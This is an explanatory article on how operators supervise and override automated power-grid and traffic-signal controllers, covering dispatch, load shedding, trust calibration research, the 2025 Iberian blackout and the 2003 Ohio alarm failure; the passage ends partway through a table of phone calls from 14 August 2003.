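# Operator override and trust in automated power grid and traffic signal control

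## What the controllers do and what it means to trust or override them

In automated power grids and traffic signals, software makes operating decisions that people once made by hand, such as how much each power station produces, which air conditioners pause on a hot afternoon, and how long a light stays green. Operators in control rooms and traffic management centres supervise the software and can override it by replacing, blocking or altering its decisions. Letting a bad decision stand or interfering with a good one costs money, and on a grid either mistake can black out a city.

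Each controller repeatedly takes measurements, computes an action and carries it out. Controllers repeat this cycle at very different speeds, and the speed largely determines what a person can do about any one decision.

### Automatic generation control

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so production has to match consumption at every moment. The grid's frequency shows how closely they match. The target in North America is 60 hertz (cycles per second). Frequency rises when supply exceeds demand and falls when a power station suddenly goes offline.

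The earliest responses to such a loss involve no central software. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) gives the usual sequence. For up to about 12 seconds, the momentum of the spinning generators resists the change in frequency. Between 10 and 60 seconds, governors, the speed controls on individual generators, raise output enough to stop the fall in frequency but not to return it to 60 Hz. Automatic generation control then restores it over roughly one to ten minutes.

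It runs separately in each balancing area, a stretch of grid with metered borders and one organisation responsible for the balance inside them. The software reads the frequency and the flows on lines to neighbouring areas, typically every two to six seconds. At least every six seconds it reduces them to one number in megawatts, the area control error:

ACE = (actual net exports − scheduled net exports) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

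Imports count as negative exports. B is the area's frequency bias, the megawatts it owes to the common effort for each tenth of a hertz of error. It carries a minus sign by convention, and the 10 converts it to whole hertz. (The full formula adds small corrections for meter error and, in the western grid, for clock drift.)

In NERC's worked example, an area has arranged to import 300 megawatts but is importing 310. Its bias is −50 megawatts per 0.1 hertz, and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The exchange term is −10 and the frequency term is +5, so the error is −5 and the area should generate 5 megawatts more, even though the frequency is already a little high. Its share of lowering the frequency would be a 5-megawatt cut in generation, but its excess import calls for a 10-megawatt increase.

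The software then sends participating plants signals to raise or lower output, or new output targets, to push the error towards zero. The calculation doesn't use prices. Operators monitor the error and keep it within limits that grow with the size of the area. When the automatic response falls short, they make manual adjustments or buy power from neighbours. They don't approve individual signals, which go out every few seconds, too often for anyone to review each one.

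### Five-minute dispatch

Automatic generation control corrects small errors around a plan. The plan comes from economic dispatch, a program that decides how much each plant should produce over the next few minutes. Its inputs are a demand forecast, the offers that plant owners have submitted (so many megawatts at such a price), the speed at which each plant can change its output, and the limits of the transmission lines. In its simplest form the problem is to

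minimise Σ pᵢgᵢ, subject to Σ gᵢ = D, 0 ≤ gᵢ ≤ Gᵢ, and no line above its limit,

where pᵢ is plant i's price, gᵢ the output it gets, Gᵢ the most it has offered, and D the demand.

Suppose a city needs 150 megawatts. Plant A offers up to 100 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, plant B up to 80 at $35, and plant C up to 60 at $90. The software ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive, which is called the merit order. It takes all 100 megawatts from A, the remaining 50 from B and nothing from C. This costs $3,750 per hour.

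If the line from B to the city can carry only 30 megawatts, the $3,750 dispatch would overload it. The cheapest feasible dispatch, meaning the cheapest one that breaks no physical limit, is then 100 megawatts from A, 30 from B and 20 from C, at $4,850 an hour. The software is right to leave B's remaining power unsold, even though it is cheaper than C's. The industry calls it a skip when an operator passes over a cheaper offer for a more expensive one. A skip may or may not have a reason like the limit on B's line.

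The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's grid. (In such names, "operator" means an organisation; elsewhere it means the person on shift.) Under CAISO's *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff* (2026), the dispatch program runs every five minutes, starting about seven and a half minutes before the interval it is planning for. It plans several intervals ahead but issues binding instructions only for the next one, and an operator reviews them before they go out. The operator must also accept any instruction to start up a power station.

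The generation dispatcher does this, and CAISO's *Real-Time Market Activities* (2024) describes the steps. The dispatcher compares the demand forecast with what customers used, adjusts the forecast if it seems off, reviews the results, releases them, and then checks that the plants are following them. If the program fails to find a solution, a backup run gives the dispatcher a plain merit-order list that ignores transmission limits and losses. For the three plants above, that list would again propose 50 megawatts from B, and the dispatcher would have to notice the line's 30-megawatt limit.

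### Demand response and traffic signals

Demand response changes consumption instead of production. When a utility or grid company expects a shortage or very high prices, it calls an event by sending a signal to thermostats, water heaters or factories whose owners have signed up, and they cut or postpone their use, often for a few hours. The decision is based on forecast demand, available supply and temperature. The aim is to cut peak demand by a certain number of megawatts without driving customers out of the programme. Events happen on a limited number of days, so this loop is far slower than the others. Utility staff supervise it, but households in effect do too, because many programmes let customers turn the cooling back on.

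CAISO also accepts demand response into its real-time market, where it competes with power stations. If households that aren't behind a congested line offered to pause 20 megawatts of air conditioning at $60, they would displace plant C in the example and lower the hourly cost from $4,850 to $4,250. In a much blunter version that involves no human decision in the moment, relays cut off predefined customers within seconds, or fractions of a second, once frequency falls below a set value.

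An ordinary traffic signal follows a fixed plan for the time of day or responds to waiting cars within preset limits. Adaptive signal control recalculates the timings using data from wire loops in the road, cameras or radar, at intervals from seconds to several minutes depending on the system. It is usually designed to reduce delay and stops along a whole route. Traffic engineers and operators supervise it from a management centre and can return a junction to its fixed plan.

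Adaptive control has a long history, but most agencies do not use it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025) reports a 2023 survey in which 36 percent of state transportation districts that run signals used it, as did 21 percent of local agencies. Among the state districts that used it, 86 percent covered fewer than a quarter of their intersections, and only 11 percent of local adopters covered all of theirs. Far more agencies, 91 percent of the districts and 62 percent of the local agencies, had preemption or priority equipment, which lets a fire engine, a train or a bus change the normal timings.

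### Rules and optimisation, with little machine learning

Nearly all of these controllers are conventional software, and few deployed ones learned their behaviour from data. Area control error is an arithmetic calculation. Economic dispatch is an optimisation program whose objective and constraints engineers wrote. A demand response event is mostly a schedule with a threshold, and the widely installed adaptive signal systems use traffic models and fixed rules.

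Machine learning is used mainly in the forecasts that feed the controllers. ERCOT, which runs the grid for about 90 percent of Texas's electricity demand, is a fairly typical case. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools in use, one that forecasts how full the state's batteries will be and another that forecasts how much electricity large flexible customers will use. A third tool, for spotting abnormal prices, was still in development. The paper lists real-time optimisation only as a potential use, to speed up network calculations that are too slow to run as widely as staff would like. ERCOT says adoption has been slow partly because it is hard to explain what such models do.

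The same document reports that when ERCOT's staff investigated abnormal market prices, they traced most of them to erroneous data going into the older dispatch software. Some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. An operator deciding whether to trust a dispatch is therefore often judging whether its input data are correct.

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes control-room work at RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid. Much of that work had no automated controller. When a line was overloaded, operators mostly came up with remedies themselves, such as rerouting power by switching, and tried them in a simulator before acting.

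This is changing, though slowly for actual control. In October 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to repair first, but that uneven results and outputs nobody can audit were holding back wider use. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the US Department of Energy is paying for tools that would go further, including AI that advises operators in real time.

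### Override, trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the controller will do its job in a given situation. Reliance is the act of letting the controller's decision stand, whatever the person believes about it. Over-reliance means letting a wrong decision stand when the person could have caught the error. Under-reliance means overriding or ignoring a correct decision.

In the three-plant example, suppose an engineer has typed the limit on B's line as 300 megawatts instead of 30. The software instructs B to produce 50, the line overloads, and a screen in the control room shows the overload. An operator who leaves the dispatch alone has over-relied on the software. If no screen could have revealed the problem, the operator was merely unlucky. Now suppose a crew has strengthened the line and the software has the correct new limit, but an operator who remembers the old one holds B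 to 30 and calls on C for the other 20. This under-reliance costs $1,100 an hour.

Much of the vocabulary dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on how people deal with automation. They defined "use" as voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and "disuse" is neglecting automation that could have helped. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a function without regard to the effect on human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

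Disuse, in their account, commonly starts with false alarms. When faults are rare, even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds. If a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm catches 99 percent of faults but sounds wrongly on 1 percent of healthy checks, it will sound about eleven times over 1,000 checks. About ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is reacting sensibly to experience, but will also ignore it when the fault is real.

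People's trust in an automated system should match the system's ability. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) calls this match calibration. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See also wanted trust to have resolution, meaning that it should change when the system's ability changes. A dispatcher who is equally confident in the software on a mild evening and during a heatwave with half the sensors down has poor resolution, even if that confidence is about right on average. They also wanted trust to be specific, so that doubts about the demand forecast, for instance, need not spread to the whole dispatch program.

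Grid specialists have applied these ideas to control rooms, where three to five dispatchers typically work 12-hour shifts. In *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations*, Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon (2021) similarly warned the industry that too much trust leads people to miss system errors, and too little leads them to reject tools that work.

But trust does not determine what people do. Lee and See treated it as an attitude, formed from beliefs, that feeds an intention, which may or may not become an action. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time all affect whether trust leads to action. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to switch it on. A dispatcher with serious doubts about automatic generation control will usually leave it running, since the alternative is to adjust plants' output by telephone or keyboard to correct an error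 that changes every few seconds.

A survey of operators' trust is weak evidence about their reliance on automation, and even weaker evidence about whether that reliance is justified. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI and argued for scoring each decision against the correctness of the advice. Counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough, because someone who accepts everything from an accurate system gets a high score without telling good advice from bad. Experimenters can score decisions this way because they know the right answers. On a grid, finding the right answer may take days of analysis, and sometimes nobody ever finds it, because the same events can't be repeated with a different decision.

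*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, October 2026) reports an experiment that measured the gap between trust and delegation. The researchers recruited 56 people at the Politecnico di Milano, mostly computer science and engineering students, for seven tasks each. Participants watched a short video of everyday activity, answered a question about the order of events, and then saw an answer that the researchers attributed to an AI. They rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose a policy for a similar task in future: reject the AI's help, use it but check the output independently, or delegate fully.

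Participants chose to check in 230 of the 392 trials, to reject in 114 and to delegate fully in 48. They gave a high trust rating, 3 or 4, in 217 trials, but still kept control by checking or rejecting in 172 of those (79.3 percent). Even at the top rating, they chose to check in 37 of 64 trials. They delegated fully with a rating of 2 or below in only three trials.

Still, when a participant's trust rating was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a more hands-off policy were about fifteen times higher (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 31). The odds of delegating more also rose by about 22 percent with each task in the session, but trust ratings showed no matching trend. Chiatti and her co-authors could not tell whether learning, fatigue or growing comfort caused the rise. If operators also come to delegate more over months on shift, asking them about their trust might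 not reveal the change.

That last step is a guess, because the evidence comes from a laboratory setting very different from a control room. The participants judged home videos and said what they intended to do in a later task that never took place. Their choice had no consequences, and checking took one click. A dispatcher who gets new instructions every five minutes has to spend time on each check, which could lower the share who keep control to well below 79 percent. The prospect of having to explain a blackout could raise it.

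## Deciding what the controller may do without asking

Engineers and managers decide which actions the controller may take without asking the operator, often years before the operator's shift. They decide separately for each kind of action. In California, the dispatcher reviews and releases five-minute instructions in batches, but has to accept each power station start-up individually. A running plant can reverse a change in output five minutes later, while a plant started from cold burns fuel for hours.

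### From advice to later review

The best-known scale of automation has ten levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Grids and traffic signals mostly use four arrangements.

At the cautious end, the controller only suggests a remedy, and a person decides what to do and carries it out. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, give the example of GridOptions, a control-room tool that sets out evidence for and against several options. Advice suits rare decisions that allow plenty of time, especially when the operator may know something the software doesn't, for example that a repair crew is standing next to the line.

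When each action needs approval, the controller prepares the action and waits for a person to accept it. This takes the person less effort than working from advice, and they can still stop a bad action before it does harm if they check it properly. Approval suits expensive or irreversible actions that come up a few times an hour and can wait a minute or two.

A controller that acts unless vetoed announces what it is about to do, waits for a set time, and goes ahead if nobody objects. A household that receives notice of a demand response event and does nothing has in effect agreed to it. This arrangement lets the controller act when people are busy, but it can't distinguish an operator who agrees from one who is too distracted to respond. The arrangement is safest when someone can undo the action afterwards.

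Finally, the controller may act first and leave people to review the record later. Automatic generation control and most adaptive traffic signals work this way. People still control the settings and limits, but not individual actions.

The number of decisions often determines whether the controller may act without asking. Five-minute dispatch produces 12 batches of instructions an hour, which a dispatcher can at least look at. Automatic generation control sends each plant a signal every four seconds, or 900 an hour. A hundred junctions with 90-second signal cycles go through 4,000 cycles an hour, and no traffic centre has the staff to approve them.

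Where approval is possible, it is worth having if

p × q × C > W,

where p is the chance that a proposed action is wrong, q the chance that the person notices, C the cost of the wrong action, and W the cost of waiting, including the person's time. Suppose one dispatch in 500 is wrong, a wrong one costs $100,000, and the dispatcher catches half of them. Approval then saves $100 per dispatch on average, so it pays if waiting costs $40. If the dispatcher has clicked "accept" all day and now catches only one error in ten, it saves $20 and no longer pays. Reversibility lowers C, because an operator can undo the mistake before it has cost much. In an emergency W may be the cost of a blackout.

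*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes grading authority by risk alone. AI would have full autonomy over low-risk routine work, propose decisions under human supervision at moderate risk, and leave the final decision to people when the risk is high. That is a reasonable default for a hospital or a bank, but on a grid it fails in the cases that matter most. Cutting off a whole district is among the riskiest actions in grid operation, and sometimes it has to happen before anyone could read a request for approval. Liu and Xu recognise that autonomous systems can act faster than people react, but their three tiers don't allow for it.

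People can review automated recommendations more easily when work is planned in advance. Leyli-abadi and colleagues point out that air traffic flow planners work up to seven days ahead, which leaves ample time for review. Grid companies also plan a day ahead, so a person can sensibly approve a plan at noon even though its execution the next day will be far too fast to approve.

### Load shedding at low frequency

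When a grid suddenly loses a large share of its generation, frequency falls at a rate of roughly

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power, S the total capacity of the generators still spinning, and H their inertia constant, the number of seconds for which their stored energy of motion could supply full output. Take Europe's 50 hertz, a loss equal to 10 percent of capacity and an H of 5 seconds. Frequency then falls by half a hertz per second and reaches 49 hertz in two seconds. Governors and other automatic reserves slow the fall, but they may not stop it. If it continues, power stations disconnect to protect their own machinery, which makes the shortage worse.

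In automatic load shedding, relays cut off predefined customers to stop the grid's frequency from falling. Each relay measures the frequency in its own substation and acts without a message from the control room. A 2017 EU regulation on grid emergencies requires the countries of continental Europe to disconnect at least 5 percent of their load at 49 hertz and a total of about 45 percent by 48 hertz, in at least six steps.

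The controller decides when to cut power, but people make every other decision in this scheme. They choose the thresholds, the neighbourhoods to disconnect and the hospitals to leave connected, and operators decide when to reconnect everybody. The case for letting the controller act without asking is very strong, because a mistaken cut leaves some customers without power for a while, whereas failing to make a necessary cut can leave all of them without it.

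But the relays can only do what their designers foresaw. North America's standard asks designers to plan for a shortage of up to 25 percent of the load in any part of the grid that might break away, and real shortages can be larger. On 4 July 2025 a broken wire put a 400-kilovolt line in the Czech Republic out of service. A couple of minutes later generation in the area dropped unexpectedly, other lines overloaded and disconnected, and the area was left on its own. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), generation and load in the area were so far apart that automatic load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling, and the area collapsed immediately. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission grid companies.)

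### The monitor in the signal cabinet

Traffic engineers solve a similar problem more neatly, by using two separate devices. The cabinet beside a signalled junction usually holds a controller, which runs the timings, and a conflict monitor, also called a malfunction management unit, which has no part in choosing them.

The monitor measures the voltage on the wires that feed the lamps, so it checks the signals drivers are actually shown rather than those the controller commanded. A programming card lists which movements may have a green light together. If a combination that isn't listed, such as the main road and the side street, has green for about half a second, the monitor overrides the controller and sets the signals flashing. Drivers then treat the junction as a stop or give-way junction. The signals usually keep flashing until a technician comes to reset the monitor. Modern units also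 react to a missing red light or a yellow that is too short.

This limits the optimiser without anyone having to watch it. Whatever signals the optimiser commands, the junction will not show crossing greens for longer than the monitor takes to react. This holds whether the optimiser uses fixed rules or a neural network, and even if its programmers made mistakes. Engineers can test the monitor separately because its task is much simpler than working out good timings.

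It does not protect against timings that are legal but bad. An optimiser that kept the side street on red for ten minutes would never trigger it. But operators have time to notice and correct that kind of error, and the harm is mostly delay. It is therefore sensible to leave slow mistakes that take judgement to people and use the device for fast, dangerous ones that engineers can define in advance.

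The arrangement also depends on having a safe state to fall back on. For example, the signals at a junction can flash red all night. On the grid, a protective relay can save a power station by disconnecting it, but the rest of the grid may have been relying on that station.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in the first European blackout caused by excessively high voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that it affected more than 50 million people and that restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators, led by experts from two grid companies that the blackout had not affected. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026.

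Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the magnetic and electric fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Coils absorb it and pull the voltage down. Capacitors produce it and push the voltage up. A transmission line does both, and its net production is roughly

aV² − bI²,

where V is the voltage, I the current, and a and b constants for that line. A lightly loaded line therefore raises the voltage. Reactive power doesn't travel well, so operators need the means to absorb it close to where the trouble is. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, notes that few of the conventional plants controlling voltage that day were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar power was.

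The sequence below combines the panel's findings, as summarised in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), with details from Bialek and Power Magazine.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage swing 0.63 times a second, mainly in Iberia. The cause is the electronic controls of a renewable plant. |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower swing sets Iberian generators against those of eastern Europe. |
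| By 12:32:00 | The swings have died away. Voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid is below 420. |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts, and small wind and solar units lose another 208. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, taking 355 megawatts with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, a loss of 727 megawatts. |
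| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, a loss of 928 megawatts. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the collapse is complete. |

For the first half hour, operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, had time to act. They reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France, changed how the direct-current link to France worked and disconnected some reactors, the large coils that lower voltage. Most of these steps followed a protocol agreed with the French grid company. Together they stopped the swings but also raised the voltage, because more lines were carrying lighter loads and fewer reactors were absorbing reactive power. The panel found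 that the voltage was still within the permitted range afterwards.

Then the voltage began to rise by itself. Spain's renewable plants mostly absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. When they reduced output, they also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage went up. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing it entirely and slightly reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage further.

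In the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the transformer at Granada tripped 57 seconds after the first loss of output, and total collapse followed 27 seconds later. According to Bialek, voltage on the Spanish transmission grid stayed below its 435-kilovolt limit until 12:33:18 and rose sharply in the south over the next three seconds. Plants were disconnecting well before then. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) attributes this to high voltage, not visible at transmission level, at the collector substations where wind and solar plants join the grid. A section of the panel's report, reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), records voltage more than 10 percent above nominal for 16 seconds. Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents counts only excesses lasting more than 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that caused the blackout was not officially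 a voltage violation.

### Which voltage controls were manual

Red Eléctrica's operators connected and disconnected reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected. Connecting more had helped steady the voltage until then, but the panel concluded that operators could not have connected the rest in time. Operators had disconnected some of those reactors minutes earlier because swings were pulling the voltage too low.

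By the usual criteria, connecting shunt reactors was a poor choice for manual control. It is cheap, an operator can reverse it, and it doesn't happen often, but when voltage is rising out of control it has to happen within seconds. Bialek reports that about half of France's shunt reactors can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly.

Automation would also have difficulties. A reactor changes the voltage in one large step, and an automatic switch that acted too quickly might have connected and disconnected reactors at the wrong moments during the earlier swings. Engineers would have to build in delays, as they already do for the transformers that adjust voltage between the transmission and local grids. Those delays made the transformers too slow to help on 28 April.

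The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Faster access to the idle 42 percent of the reactors would have provided some of that reserve, but automatic reactors alone might not have been enough. Operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying, pv magazine reported.

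The automatic layers did not stop the blackout either. Load shedding worked as designed, but it was meant for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers raised the voltage further, because it removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and because it reduced the load on the lines. Bialek reports, however, that investigators found blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

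Like a conflict monitor, the relays that disconnected the plants acted at once and on their own when a measurement reached a set limit. Each one protected a single plant and made conditions worse for its neighbours. The panel found that owners had set some relays to act below the voltage the rules required plants to withstand, and some to act with no delay. It could not establish what caused most of the disconnections in the final second before 12:33:18, partly because data were missing. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel had significant difficulty obtaining good records from several Spanish generating companies and local networks.

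Accounts differ on how strongly the panel recommends automating reactors. Power Magazine says the panel wants grid companies to put them under automatic control. Enlit, another trade publication, says companies should analyse the options in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. The summaries are clearer on the panel's other recommendations. Generators should adjust reactive power automatically as voltage changes, wherever possible, and operators should see their remaining reserves in real time. Emergency schemes should detect fast voltage changes as well as low frequency, and grid companies should check the settings of plants' protective relays. The recommendations are all voluntary, although Spain began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025.

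### The dispute over responsibility

The panel assigned no blame and left liability to national authorities. A representative of the CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator, made the same point to the lower house of parliament.

Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing after the final report on the blackout, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. In its own account, Red Eléctrica (2025) maintained that the conventional plants it had kept running were sufficient and offered resources for controlling voltage. The power companies' association blames Red Eléctrica. The consultancy Compass Lexecon and the research institute INESC TEC, which the association commissioned to study the blackout, found that the main cause was too little capacity to absorb reactive power and poor management of the system, according to Strategic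 Energy's *"The blackout could have been prevented," states the latest aelėc report* (2025).

Red Eléctrica and the generators' owners both have a lot to lose, and the panel's findings give some support to each. Red Eléctrica was responsible for operating the reactors, and Bialek counts only ten conventional plants available for voltage control, fewer than usual. A replacement plant did not connect in time. But several large generators failed to absorb the reactive power asked of them, and owners were responsible for their plants' relay settings. Spain's rules did not penalise generators for this failure, and they allowed voltages above Portugal's limit of 420 kilovolts.

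In April 2026 the regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and power companies. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reported that the CNMC had found signs of non-compliance, some of it prolonged. Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations* counted 56 proceedings, three of them for alleged "very serious" offences. One of the three is against Red Eléctrica and two are against nuclear plant operators. The nuclear industry's association replied that the cases against nuclear owners had nothing to do with the blackout or safety.

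The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the regulator had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements.

Liu and Xu tie responsibility to control, and say people should be able to show that they exercised reasonable control at the critical stage. Nobody in the control room had any control in the last 27 seconds. People can fairly answer only for the earlier decisions about how to schedule the plants, how to set the relays and whether to leave the reactors on manual.

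### What the rules require

North American rules give operators both the power and the duty to act. Under NERC's standard TOP-001, a transmission operator (the organisation, acting through its staff on shift) must keep its area reliable through its own actions or by instructing others. Generators and local networks must obey unless the instruction is unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. Formal authority may not be enough for someone who has to cut off a city's power. After the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, the official investigators recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines.

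NERC also requires automatic load shedding, which happens without operator approval. Under its emergency standard, operators must be able to shed load by hand quickly enough for the emergency, and their plans must minimise overlap with the automatic scheme. Otherwise an operator might cut off customers who were part of that scheme, leaving the relays less load to disconnect when frequency fell.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The article therefore does not require people to approve every action, and a system that acts first and lets people review its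 actions later could comply.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and in the supply of electricity. Software that only follows rules written by people isn't AI under the Act, so frequency relays and conflict monitors are excluded, as is probably much conventional dispatch and signal software. A learned system that decided when to connect reactors to prevent a collapse would very likely count as a safety component, but one that forecasts demand might not. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

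In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, non-binding guidance on using AI in the computer systems that run physical equipment. They advise owners to keep a person involved in important decisions and to build in failsafes so that the plant keeps running if the AI fails or someone has to bypass it. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions.

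Keeping a person in the loop would not have helped with the reactors after 12:32:57. A failsafe might have helped, but only if its designers had anticipated high voltage.

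## Watching the controller and noticing when it is wrong

Operators can only override a mistake they have noticed. Nobody had time to notice anything in the last seconds of the Iberian blackout. But people also miss much slower failures, because a broken controller can display numbers that look normal. Operators in Ohio had nearly two hours to discover such a failure in 2003, and engineers in Germany had nearly two days in 2019.

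### What an operator can check

Substations send measurements to the control room every few seconds. The operator can check that they are still arriving, but this is hard because some equipment sends a new value only when the reading changes. If the link fails, the last number stays on the screen, just as it would if the flow were steady.

The operator can also check whether the numbers fit together. Power flowing into a substation has to flow out again, apart from small losses. Suppose 150 megawatts arrive on one line and leave on two others, 95 on one and 55 on the other. If the meter on the 95-megawatt line had frozen earlier at 70, the readings would leave 25 megawatts unaccounted for. The operator would know that one of the three readings was wrong, but not which.

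A state estimator makes this comparison for the whole network. It looks for the condition x, meaning the voltages at every substation, that comes closest to explaining all the readings at once:

minimise Σ wᵢ(zᵢ − hᵢ(x))²,

where zᵢ is measurement i, hᵢ(x) the reading that condition x would produce, and wᵢ a weight that is larger for more accurate instruments. If the remaining error is small, the readings agree with each other and with the model. If the model includes a line that is actually out of service, nothing fits well, and the program returns a poor solution or none. Grid companies feed good solutions into contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of one line or power station at a time and lists the overloads that would follow.

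Operators can't watch thousands of readings, so they depend on alarms and assume nothing is wrong when none sound. That assumption is reasonable only while the alarm software works. If alarms arrive at random, at an average of λ per minute, the chance of hearing none for t minutes is e^(−λt). With one alarm every five minutes on average, about one half-hour in 400 would pass without an alarm by chance. Real alarms come in bursts, so long silences are more common than this formula predicts, but a long silence on a busy afternoon is still a reason to test the software.

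Operators can settle many doubts about a reading by checking a second source. For example, a neighbouring company measures the other end of a shared line, and an operator can call and ask for its reading. This helps only if the two readings come from different instruments and travel by different routes.

### The alarm failure in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from northern Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs the afternoon from logs, interviews and telephone transcripts. FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, and its reliability coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), was responsible for monitoring a wider region.

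MISO lost its overview first. At about 12:15 its state estimator produced a solution with too large an error, because a line had gone out of service and nobody had yet linked its status to the software. An analyst switched off the automatic run, which normally started every five minutes, and corrected the line's status. By 13:07 the analyst had good results from both the estimator and the contingency analysis, but forgot to switch the automatic run back on before going to lunch.

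MISO discovered this at about 14:40. By then another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had failed, but the model still listed it as in service, so the estimator could not reach a solution. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that Stuart–Atlanta was the problem. A MISO operator replied, wrongly, that the line was in service. The engineer kept trying for about twenty minutes, until the operator called PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, and learned that the line was out. The tools were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

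FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled at 14:14 while processing an alarm. From then on it produced no alarms on screen or on paper, and FirstEnergy's system had no function to warn of the failure. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate data. Unprocessed data piled up behind the stalled alarm, and the server failed at 14:41. The alarm program moved to the backup server, still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Screens that usually refreshed within three seconds then took up to 59 seconds. The pens on several wall charts drew flat lines, and the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

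Each server failure sent an automatic page to FirstEnergy's computer staff. They restarted the main server at 15:08, saw from its diagnostics that every expected process was running, and believed they had fixed it, but the alarms were still frozen. The computer staff hadn't told the operators about the server failures and didn't ask whether alarms were coming in again.

Meanwhile, three of the area's 345-kilovolt lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. FirstEnergy's operators got most of their information about this by telephone.

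| Time | Caller | What the caller reported | Response at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility | The shared Star–South Canton line had disconnected and reconnected at 14:27 | Operators had seen nothing at their end. They discussed it at 14:51 and let it drop |
| 15:19 | AEP | Equipment at its substation confirmed the event | No alarms, so no problem |
| From 15:35 | Two power stations and FirstEnergy's Pennsylvania control centre | Voltage spikes and triggered fault recorders | Something was wrong, but probably on someone else's system |
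| 15:45 | AEP | Star–South Canton was out, and other lines were overloaded | Operators accepted that the line was out |
| 15:56 | PJM | The Sammis–Star line was overloaded | Operators could not confirm it and thought AEP had lost equipment |

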